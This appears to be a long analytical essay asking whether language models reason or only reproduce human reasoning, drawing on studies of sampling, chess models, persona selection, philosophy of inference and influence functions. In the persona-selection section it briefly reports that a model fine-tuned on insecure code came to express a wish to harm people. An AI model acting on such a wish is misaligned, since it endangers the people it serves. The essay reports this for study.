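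People on internet forums about AI have concluded that being rational is only one of many things a model can imitate. A model that can continue a logician's writing can also continue a crank's, and a better imitator will do both better. In the test with Professor Smith, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones under the ordinary prompt. A common reply is that texts often give a result without the working, so the network has to find its own method of reaching it, which may not resemble anyone's written reasoning. This seems right, but the network is still reproducing the author's result, including any mistakes.

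### Answers that may not be attempts

If a base model is continuing an author's text, its answer to a question may not be an attempt to answer correctly. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise this objection to the many studies that test base models for reasoning. A textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern might answer a multiple-choice question with C and then explain why C is wrong. If the researcher's software reads only the first letter, it will record a failure of reasoning.

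Chan and colleagues also think that a base model's valid conclusions may be accidental. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", it follows that Sam made dinner. If the second premise is instead "Sam made dinner", it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch, since Sam may have cooked anyway. But a model could produce both conclusions by writing the name that has appeared only once and then copying the words that came after it. Other researchers have found circuits in language models that carry out these two steps. Chan and colleagues wrote 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form, each ending in "Therefore", and ran them through 13 base models. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds as this procedure predicts.

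Chan and colleagues conclude that these models follow patterns of wording without regard to validity, but their argument also allows that the models detect the fallacy and predict an author who would write it. A careful author would rarely write "therefore" after the second pair of premises, because nothing new follows from them. Somebody who does write it is probably about to commit the fallacy or quote it as an example. A network that detected the fallacy and predicted its author correctly would complete the prompt in the same way as one that only copied words. Putting the premises in the middle of a careful logic lesson might distinguish the two, since the network that only copied words would give the same completion as before.

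So these results are poor evidence for or against the no-choice claim. Chan and colleagues recommend testing post-trained models instead, because developers have trained these models to answer correctly, and warn that findings about base models may not apply to them.

### Selecting without checking

A little arithmetic shows how far selection can go when nothing examines the argument. Suppose a base model gives the right solution to a problem a probability of 0.4, and treat each whole solution as a single draw. In case A, six different errors have a probability of 0.1 each. In case B, one popular error has the whole 0.6. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before the software rescales them:

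- Case A: 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73
- Case B: 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

The same setting helps a great deal in case A but hurts in case B, where the error is already the more likely solution. Voting has a similar effect. If the software draws 40 solutions at the original temperature and keeps the most common one, it keeps the right solution about 99% of the time in case A and 7% of the time in case B.

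Context can do something that temperature and voting can't, which is to change the ranking. Suppose that careful authors wrote 20% of the solutions in the training texts and were right 90% of the time, while the others were right 27.5% of the time. Together they give the original figure:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.4

A prompt that clearly signals a careful author removes the second group from the sum and raises the probability of the right solution to 0.9. A phrase that is only four times as common in careful authors' work as in the others' makes the two groups equally likely and raises that probability to 0.59. In case B, this makes the right solution slightly more likely than the popular error, so with greedy decoding, adding that one phrase would switch the model from always giving the wrong solution to always giving the right one.

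| Way of selecting | Right solution, case A | Right solution, case B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, T = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| One draw, T = 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Most common of 40 draws | 99% | 7% |
| One draw, T = 1, prompt signals a careful author | 90% | 90% |

### Votes on sums and on chess moves

Real problems could resemble either case. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested the vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, and kept the most common final answer. The largest model they tried, Google's PaLM, solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. On a harder set of algebra questions, the vote raised its score from 35.8% to 48.3%.

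Wang and colleagues suggest that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones agree less often. This describes case A, and the gains from voting imply that many of the questions were of this kind. When PaLM still got a question wrong, a wrong answer had won the vote, as usually happens in case B. Voting also can't select a solution that never appears. A smaller model scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, both with and without voting.

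Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains of thought to which PaLM assigned higher probability. With an adjustment for length, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as when every chain counted equally. The probabilities that governed PaLM's output were so similar that they hardly separated right solutions from wrong ones, and outside software did the counting. This supports the no-choice claim for those models. It doesn't rule out a preference that the network could have expressed in another way, for example if asked to compare two solutions.

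In the chess models that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Transcendence*, a low temperature takes the place of the vote. They trained small language models on text records of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating, without the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated the models by having them play against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500, higher than any player they had imitated.

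Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model needs the low temperature, at least in an idealised setting where each of k players is equally likely to have supplied any given move. A perfect imitator then plays the average of their strategies:

f(move | position) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(move | position)

When a model imitates a mix of chess players by sampling from their moves, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it plays the move with the most combined support. If weak players blunder in different ways, good moves collect support from many of them. Good moves also come out ahead if each player is good at one part of the game and plays at random elsewhere. In a chess experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, and most of the benefit came from a small number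 of positions.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players varied too little. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in that way. Consistent with this, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves, but they could measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

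These results somewhat weaken the borrowed-soundness claim. Perhaps each good move was one that some player would have made, but no player in the training games played that well throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect more modestly as "just denoising of errors", with no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Errors also matter less in chess than in proofs, because a player can win with many second-best moves, whereas one invalid step can ruin a proof.

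The "vote" in the chess experiment also involved more than counting recorded moves. After about move 16, most positions occur only once in the training games, so the network had no tally to look up. It had to extend what it had learned to a new position and give higher probability to the moves that such players would tend to make there.

### Selection by post-training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, applies the same view to assistants such as the company's own Claude. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In the formal version of this proposal, the base model starts with a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence,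 raising the probability of characters who would give that response to that request and lowering the probability of the rest.

This view helps explain some strange results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by answering that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code produced text expressing a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts included explicit requests for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both versions, but a programmer who writes it on request is following instructions, while one who inserts it secretly may be malicious. The idea that training only teaches a model to repeat certain outputs doesn't explain this difference.

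This account implies that a base model may write a bad argument even when it could write a good one, because bad arguments are common. Likewise, Marks and colleagues say that pre-trained models can write good computer code but often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable. Post-training would then shift probability towards careful work. Researchers disagree about whether training by reward does more than this, and Marks and colleagues consider the question poorly understood.

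They also describe a case in which post-training overrode the context. In the prompt, a coin flip decided whether the model would calculate a dice probability (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances in many variants of the test. So a preference that training has built into the weights can select what comes next, even when the prompt favours neither option. But this preference had nothing to do with sound reasoning, since a fair coin is equally likely to land on either side whatever follows, and a similar preference in an argument would amount to wishful thinking.

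One weakness of the account is that no answer can count against it. It can attribute a good answer to a careful character, and a bad one to a careless character or a poor performance of the careful one. Marks and colleagues do attribute some errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limits of the underlying model. Evidence from inside the network is harder to explain away. One study they cite found a direction in the internal states of post-trained models that tracks how closely the output resembles the Assistant's. The same direction exists in the base models, where it marks helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find it easier to interpret features that survive from the base model than features that post-training creates.

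### What the view concedes and what it denies

Much of the no-choice claim holds even on the mixture view. A prompt that signals a careful author selects reasoning by authorship, and careful authorship is only a rough guide to soundness. In 1888 it would have been a poor guide to the prospects of flight, because LeConte, Newcomb and Kelvin were all wrong about them. Temperature and voting also select without regard to soundness. In case B, they would have picked the popular solution just as often if it had been right and the other one wrong.

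On this view, a model doesn't have to repeat what most people have written. Felin and Holweg's imagined model of 1633 might call Galileo deluded when given an ordinary prompt, but defend him when the prompt reads like the work of a Copernican astronomer. One bad answer is therefore not enough to show the limit of a model's ability. A researcher would also have to try prompts that call for a careful reasoner and find that they fail too.

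The model's own output can also help select which reasoner it imitates. Andreas points out that no particular author is fixed at the start, and that each token the model samples adds information about who is speaking. If the first few steps of a chain of thought are careful, perhaps by chance, later steps are more likely to be careful too.

The view also doesn't explain how the network produces what a careful author would write next about a problem that no one has solved. An actor can play a chess grandmaster on stage without knowing the game, because the audience rarely follows the moves. But the actor would have to find moves as good as a grandmaster's to keep up the part for a whole game against a strong opponent.

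## The case that reproduced reasoning can still be reasoning

An actor playing a grandmaster who keeps finding grandmaster moves is playing chess at that level. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by the ethicist Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie, defends a similar view of language models. It defines reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and holds that behaviour alone can amount to this. On this view, a system that gets results by imitating how people think a problem through is reasoning.

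Kempt and Lavie agree with Bender and her co-authors that early language models lacked understanding and could not reason, and they allow that a model trained only to predict text may still be a stochastic parrot. But they think the comparison does not fit reasoning models, because these models gain information from their own output. A reasoning model can write down an approach, find an error in it and try another.

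A language model performs a fixed number of successive operations for each token, which limits what it can work out if it answers immediately. Writing out intermediate steps gets round this limit, much as paper helps someone multiply 347 by 28. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can solve more kinds of problem with such steps than without them. The proof concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights, so it doesn't establish what any trained model does. It also applies to every model that writes out its working, including some that Kempt and Lavie would class as parrots. Their distinction between parrots and reasoning models makes sense only if training by reward has made self-correction much better.

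Kempt and Lavie accept that reasoning models have limits. The models lack common sense and grounding, which is experience of the things words refer to, and this makes their reasoning brittle. Iris van Rooij and colleagues have argued from complexity theory that recreating human cognition by machine learning is impossible in practice. Kempt and Lavie reply that models which correct their own mistakes may still be more capable than such arguments suggest. They add that it would be odd to demand flawless reasoning from a machine, since most people don't reason like Aristotle, Newton or Terence Tao, and much everyday thinking relies on habit.

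This argument is more convincing if reasoning is like addition, where a simulation produces a real sum, than if it is like a storm, where a simulation produces no rain. Kempt and Lavie treat reasoning like addition because they define it by what it achieves. But their definition also mentions "one's own intellectual capacity", and a sceptic who thinks the soundness of the model's reasoning is borrowed will deny that the capacity is the model's own. They also cite a finding that is awkward for their view, that meaningless tokens have sometimes worked as well as written steps. In those cases, the extra computation seems to have helped, rather than the imitation of human reasoning.

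### A copied proof is still a proof

Euclid proved that no finite list of primes is complete. If you multiply all the primes on such a list together and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. A photocopy of this proof is as valid as the original, since validity doesn't depend on who wrote the argument down. So even if the soundness of everything a model writes were borrowed from human reasoning, readers would have no reason to reject an argument they had checked for themselves.

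Nobody thinks that a photocopier reasons when it copies a valid argument. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) explains why. An argument is a set of propositions, but an inference is a movement of thought, as when somebody who believes that it rained last night comes to believe that the streets are wet. The question about models is whether they make inferences, and a valid text can't answer it because validity is a property of arguments.

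Answers to follow-up questions are better evidence of reasoning than a recited proof. For example, an examiner could ask whether the product of the primes up to 13, plus 1, which is 30,031, is prime. A student who has only memorized Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may well say yes, half remembering that the construction produces a new prime. A student who understands the proof knows that the number only needs a prime factor missing from the list, and in fact 30,031 = 59 × 509. Since this example is in many textbooks, a model could have memorized the answer too, so it would be better to invent a variation.

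Models draw reasonable conclusions from descriptions of situations in a wide range of subjects. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that once we see that they are not simply parroting their training data, it takes little more to conclude that they perform inference. The paper deliberately uses a low standard for inference, and models do seem to meet it. That counts against the idea that they only repeat text, but a system could draw reasonable conclusions from new descriptions and still be unable to reject a bad argument for being bad.

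### Learning to reason from other people

Almost everyone who can do long division learned it from someone else. Kempt and Lavie point out that children imitate how other people reason before they grasp the principles. Adults also keep using shortcuts they have never understood. If learning from others meant that someone wasn't really reasoning, very few people would count as reasoners.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think this comparison leaves out children's ability to discover new things about the world. They class language models with writing and libraries, as technologies for passing on existing knowledge. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik described an experiment in which participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. People associate a ruler with a compass, but a teapot works better because its round base can be traced. Children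 did better at such choices than the language models of the time.

Those models are now several generations old. The task also depends on knowing what objects can do, which children learn partly by handling them, so the results are weak evidence about whether models can deduce conclusions from given premises. Training by reward gives reasoning models something closer to a child's experiments than base models get, though mostly on problems with answers that software can check. Gopnik's distinction still applies outside those problems.

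In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people. They say people are lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own views but stricter when they examine other people's arguments. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others tested this by asking participants to solve logic problems and explain their answers, then showing each participant one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer was invalid.

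If Mercier and Sperber are right, much of the soundness of human argument comes from other people's criticism. The fact that nine mathematicians had to check the unit distance proof is therefore weak evidence that models don't reason, since mathematicians check each other's proofs too. But the participants in the experiment could often tell a bad argument from a good one once they thought it was a stranger's. According to the no-choice claim, models lack this ability, and showing that people also learn by imitation doesn't prove that models have it.

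### Causes and reasons

Sceptics often argue that because a model's output comes from statistics, it does not come from reasons. The writer C. S. Lewis and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe debated an argument of the same form in Oxford on 2 February 1948. In *Miracles* (1947), Lewis had attacked naturalism, the view that nature is all there is and that natural causes determine every event. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), Lewis relied on the rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, such causes explain every thought, including the belief in naturalism. With "the statistics of text" in place of "irrational causes", the same rule would invalidate everything a language model writes.

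Anscombe also rejected naturalism in this sense, but she thought this was a bad argument against it because most natural causes are merely non-rational. The movement of blood in the brain, for example, is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and it gives nobody grounds to doubt a conclusion. A cause gives grounds for doubt when it is known for producing unreasonable beliefs, as a high fever is. Anscombe also objected to Lewis's use of "valid". According to Lewisiana.nl's *Notes to 'What Lewis really did to Miracles'*, she asked what he could mean by it beyond whatever distinguishes valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. People draw that distinction by examining the steps of an argument, which doesn't require knowing what happened in its author's brain.

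Anscombe added that if a man has good reasons for thinking something, and they are genuinely his reasons, "then his thought is rational, whatever causal statements we make about him". In *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007), the philosopher Victor Reppert finds this puzzling and objects that calling reasons genuinely somebody's own already makes a claim about what produces and sustains the belief. This seems right, since a barrister may have excellent reasons to think her client innocent and yet believe it only because she likes him.

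Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition and distinguished two senses of "because". The word gives a cause when we say that Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday, and a ground for belief when we say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet. Lewis then asked how a ground could ever bring about a belief, and rejected natural selection, experience and daily practice as answers. In 1981 Anscombe called the new version a real improvement, and wrote that nobody yet had an answer to his question about how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* mentions reports that her criticism had crushed Lewis, though accounts vary. Smilde recounts that each of them later claimed to have won.

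A pocket calculator suggests how an answer can have both a physical cause and a logical reason, at least in a simple case. When somebody enters 7 + 5, electric currents make the display show 12, but it also shows 12 because 7 + 5 is 12, since the designers arranged the circuits to follow the arithmetic. A broken calculator stuck at 12 would give the same answer, but it would also show 12 for 7 + 6. Objecting that a language model is only statistics is therefore no better than objecting that a calculator is only electricity. A sceptic would also have to argue that the computation inside the model doesn't follow the logic.

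Anscombe's distinction also helps sceptics, because some influences on a model's output are known sources of error. Examples are the popularity of a wrong answer in the training texts and a user's obvious wish to hear a particular answer. Where either explains the output, there is good reason for doubt.

### What a stricter standard requires

The calculator would not satisfy Boghossian. He thinks inference matters to the theory of knowledge because a person who infers makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion. Others can then judge whether the reason is good and hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly. Being open to judgment isn't enough, since a doctor can call somebody's digestion bad even though people have no direct control over it and so aren't responsible for it.

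On this basis Boghossian excludes machines, since we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers or users responsible. He says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him, which is a fair way to choose a subject. But the exclusion is weak support for the no-choice claim, which is about what models can do, because Boghossian would still exclude a model that reasoned much better than it does now.

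Under Boghossian's **taking condition**, a thinker makes an inference only if she draws the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. Choosing for a reason has the same kind of requirement. Boghossian imagines a depressive in the style of Woody Allen who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought leads to the second because of its content, but he isn't inferring one from the other, since he doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering. So a system's output can depend on the content of its input without any inference. Floridi and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when a model follows "smoke" with "fire".

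People who infer from last night's rain that the streets are wet seldom stop to consider whether the rain supports that conclusion. Boghossian replies that they tacitly take it to, much as an experienced phone user follows the steps for unlocking the phone without thinking of them. As evidence, he points out that people can always put "so" or "therefore" before the conclusion. Using these words is not evidence that a language model takes its premises to support its conclusion, since models write "therefore" because people do. The base models that Chan and colleagues tested completed fallacies as well as valid arguments after that word.

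In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford when he was not writing about Alice, published a dialogue that makes trouble for conditions like Boghossian's. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- Z: So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

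The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles adds a premise, C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still asks why he must accept Z. Achilles then adds D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, drawing the conclusion is still a separate step.

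If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing C, then Boghossian's thinker faces the Tortoise's regress, in which each inference requires another. Boghossian answers that people take the premises to support the conclusion by intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true, so they don't need an earlier inference. They also don't need a further inference to act on that impression, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't have to deduce each stroke.

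Carroll's puzzle also applies to a model's chain of thought. A model can write out a rule of inference, but the network must still get from that text to the conclusion. Whatever makes the model follow the rule has to be in its weights, so the written rule is poor evidence that the model followed it, and a model may follow a rule perfectly without ever stating it.

*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) contrasts Boghossian's condition with a weaker one, from the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, that fits this conclusion. In their view, a rule built into the architecture of a mind can guide inferences directly, and only the richer kinds of inference involve explicit taking. Engineers don't write rules of logic into a language model, so any such rule would have to come from training, and it should work as well for squirgles as for whales. *How LLMs Might Think* also raises the question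 of whether bad taking is still taking. It should be, since people who commit fallacies are still reasoning, and in that case a model's fallacies don't prove that it isn't reasoning.

For the American philosopher Robert Brandom, having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it, what counts in favour of applying it and what it rules out. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may become as reliable as a person, but it lacks the concept because it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, or that it is not green. Many of these inferences depend on subject matter more than on logical form. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) gives an example of such a **material inference**: a person who has twenty dollars can buy a paperback priced at twenty dollars. The inference is good, but it fails if the shop only takes cards.

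By this test language models are closer to the speaker than to the parrot, because they can draw many of the inferences that Brandom's parrot can't, though a model trained only on text has never seen the red things that the parrot can recognise. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think this missing contact with the world is decisive. In their story, retold in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a brilliant octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people and learns to impersonate one of them, but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it can't observe. Freire and colleagues point out that the parrot argument assumes that meaning depends on speakers' intentions and on the world outside language. Some theories instead define a concept by its role in inference, such as the way calling something a dog supports the conclusion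 that it is an animal. Freire and colleagues doubt that these theories fit language models either, because they also rely on representations that people have independently of language.

Brandom also requires that someone who asserts something take on a commitment. Other people can ask her to defend the assertion, or to withdraw it if it conflicts with something else she has said. As Floridi and colleagues observe, a model can produce a statement in one context and its negation in another. Within a conversation, a user can point out the conflict and see whether the model withdraws the statement with weaker support, but between conversations with different people, there is usually no earlier statement to hold the model to.

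### What behaviour can establish

| Standard | Whether behaviour could show that a model meets it |
|---|---|
| The text is a valid argument | Yes, but a photocopier can meet this standard |
| Kempt and Lavie: solving problems by imitating human steps | Yes, if the problems are new and the steps improve the results |
| Brandom: knowing what a claim implies and rules out | Mostly, by testing many unfamiliar claims |
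| Anscombe: good reasons that are genuinely the thinker's own | Partly, by changing the premises |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum: a built-in rule guides the step | Only indirectly, if performance is the same for any content |
| Boghossian: taking the premises to support the conclusion | No, unless philosophers agree on a behavioural sign of it |
| Boghossian: responsibility for reasoning well or badly | No |

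Behaviour becomes weaker evidence further down the table because different processes can produce the same text. Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in moral judgement, where it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. Evidence from inside a network can help show whether a model meets the standards in the middle of the table. Freire and colleagues describe a small model that Kenneth Li and others trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered that representation. So the model, like the one Andreas trained on his invented encyclopedia, was using the information researchers found in it.

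No such experiment would settle the question of responsibility. If responsibility depended only on how people treat a system, a model could start to reason when its users began to blame it, with no change in its weights. Boghossian can avoid this absurd result because he thinks blame is appropriate only when a thinker controls the inference and could have done otherwise. A model could have written something else because its output is sampled, but chance would have produced the different output, without any control by the model.

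## Whether a model's reasoning can be traced to particular training texts

A model that solves an equation may be repeating a text that contains the solution, filling in a familiar pattern of argument, or applying a procedure that it learned from many texts. One could test this by deleting a document from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the solution becomes less likely. If only documents containing that solution have this effect, the model is repeating text. If documents that solve other equations also have it, the model has probably learned something more general.

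Retraining a large model for each of millions of documents would be too expensive, so researchers estimate each document's effect with **influence functions**. Statisticians developed this technique in the 1970s, and computer scientists adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

### How to estimate a document's influence

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over all N training documents as low as possible. (A document's loss, L, falls as the model gives its tokens higher probability.) Now give one document, x, a little extra weight ε:

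θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/N) × Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε × L(x, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N counts the document twice, and setting it to −1/N removes it. Let f be the log-probability of the model's answer to some question. The influence of x on that answer is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) is the change in the document's loss for a small change in each weight, so it gives the direction in which the document would move the weights. The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the weights would move. ∇f(θ) then converts that movement into a change in the log-probability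 of the answer.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2, so the gradient is −2. The curvature is 4, and raising the weight increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If there are 100 training documents, counting this one twice would raise the log-probability by about 0.015, making the answer about 1.5% more likely. With a curvature of 8, the effect would be half as large.

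A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which assumes that the layers are independent, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated it from 100,000 documents and applied it only to the feed-forward layers, treating the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. They had to measure influence on the probability of a whole written answer, because correctness can't be differentiated. As a check, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it without the most influential fine-tuning documents. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

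### Documents behind facts and documents behind calculations

Ruis and colleagues studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and problems that required finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope problems and some linear equations. Both models could do their tasks at least 80% of the time.

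| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer among the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | For 55% of questions | Found twice |
| The same, larger model | For 30% of questions | Never |
| Does a document have similar influence on different questions? | Mostly not | Often, within the same task |
| Influence of a single document, relative to the information in the answer | Usually higher, and more variable | Usually lower, and steadier |
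| Over-represented sources | Wikipedia, trivia | Mathematics, research papers, StackExchange, code |

For 13 of the 20 sums, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the training data that contained the result of an individual step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked outside the top 500. Documents that explain how to do a calculation ranked much higher. A document giving the method for calculating a slope was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One such document was JavaScript code that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁, and another was a multiple-choice question with that formula as its answer.

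The same documents also tended to help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. To test whether this was only because the questions look alike, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked similar but needed no step-by-step reasoning. For these, the correlation mostly disappeared. They conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from the documents rather than retrieving answers. If so, the models got the formula for a slope from people but worked out the correct result for a new pair of points themselves, like the pupil who has learned long division.

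The result is less secure than the table may suggest. The documents that mattered most for reasoning may be so rare that none of them fell into the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since subtracting and multiplying small numbers is about the most common mathematics there is, and the documents they did find were plainly relevant. Also, most tokens in a worked solution are ordinary wording, such as "First, let's evaluate the expression", so a document that teaches a model to set out its steps in that way could have a large influence without affecting the calculation. Some of the correlation between questions seems to have come from the formatting of the steps. The rankings were also somewhat noisy, and in the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top-ranked document had nothing to do with the question.

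### Checking the estimates by retraining

A low rank is evidence that a document didn't matter only if influence functions reliably give high ranks to the documents that did. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another without the sentences that could teach a particular fact or grammatical construction. If only the first model learned it, the removed sentences had probably taught it. They then looked for those sentences among the ten that influence functions ranked highest.

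Success varied a lot. For quantifiers after "there are", as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was about 30%, though a simple keyword search got every one right. For Wikipedia facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the sentences returned by one version of the method named both places, and 66% named just one. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

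This weakens part of the case for procedures. If the method often misses the sentences a model learned a fact from, then the absence of worked answers from the top 500 documents doesn't prove that Cohere's models didn't use them. The contrast with factual questions is harder to dismiss, because the same method, applied to the same models, did find many of the factual answers. Sindlinger and colleagues also used tiny models and didn't test reasoning tasks. Checking estimates by retraining takes a lot of computation even for simpler tasks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports using about 5,700 hours of processor time for this check.

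Ruis and colleagues did not examine the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to that stage. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Difficult mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and programming. Passages in which a solution continued with an attempt at a different approach after reaching the right answer also helped. In mathematics, the most influential tokens were often logical connectives.

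Kou and colleagues then replaced easy mathematics problems in the training data with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy in programming rose by 1.5 percentage points. This experiment changed the training data rather than only estimating its influence, but the competition has 30 problems, so the mathematics gain amounts to three more correct answers. The models seem to learn a way of working from such texts, and this is further from the wording of any text than a formula is. They still learned it from texts, in this case ones written by a stronger model.

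Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on a frontier model, because computing influence functions requires both the weights and the training data. Even a developer would need a huge amount of computation, since ranking the documents for a single question takes about as much as training on them.

### Problems that no longer fit the text

Changing a familiar problem takes far fewer resources, and anyone with access to a model can do it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the usual assumptions behind eleven kinds of task. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 made hardly any mistakes adding two-digit numbers in base ten but many in base nine. Across the tasks, models usually did worse on the altered version but still better than chance.

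This suggests that the models had partly general procedures that worked best under familiar conditions. People who can add also make more mistakes in base nine. A model that only repeated sums from its training texts would have done much worse, since those texts contain few sums in base nine.

An Apple team including Iman Mirzadeh published a similar test in 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the total is 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones, probably because school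 problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Models that can prove new theorems are unlikely to get the problem about Oliver's kiwis wrong, but this is an inference from their other abilities, not a measurement. A high score today would also be weaker evidence than it would have been then, because the tests and many discussions of them have been on the internet for years, so newly altered problems would be more informative.

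### A mirage outside the training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what it has seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used an artificial world of short letter strings and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The training texts show a string, the operations to apply, the intermediate result and the final answer.

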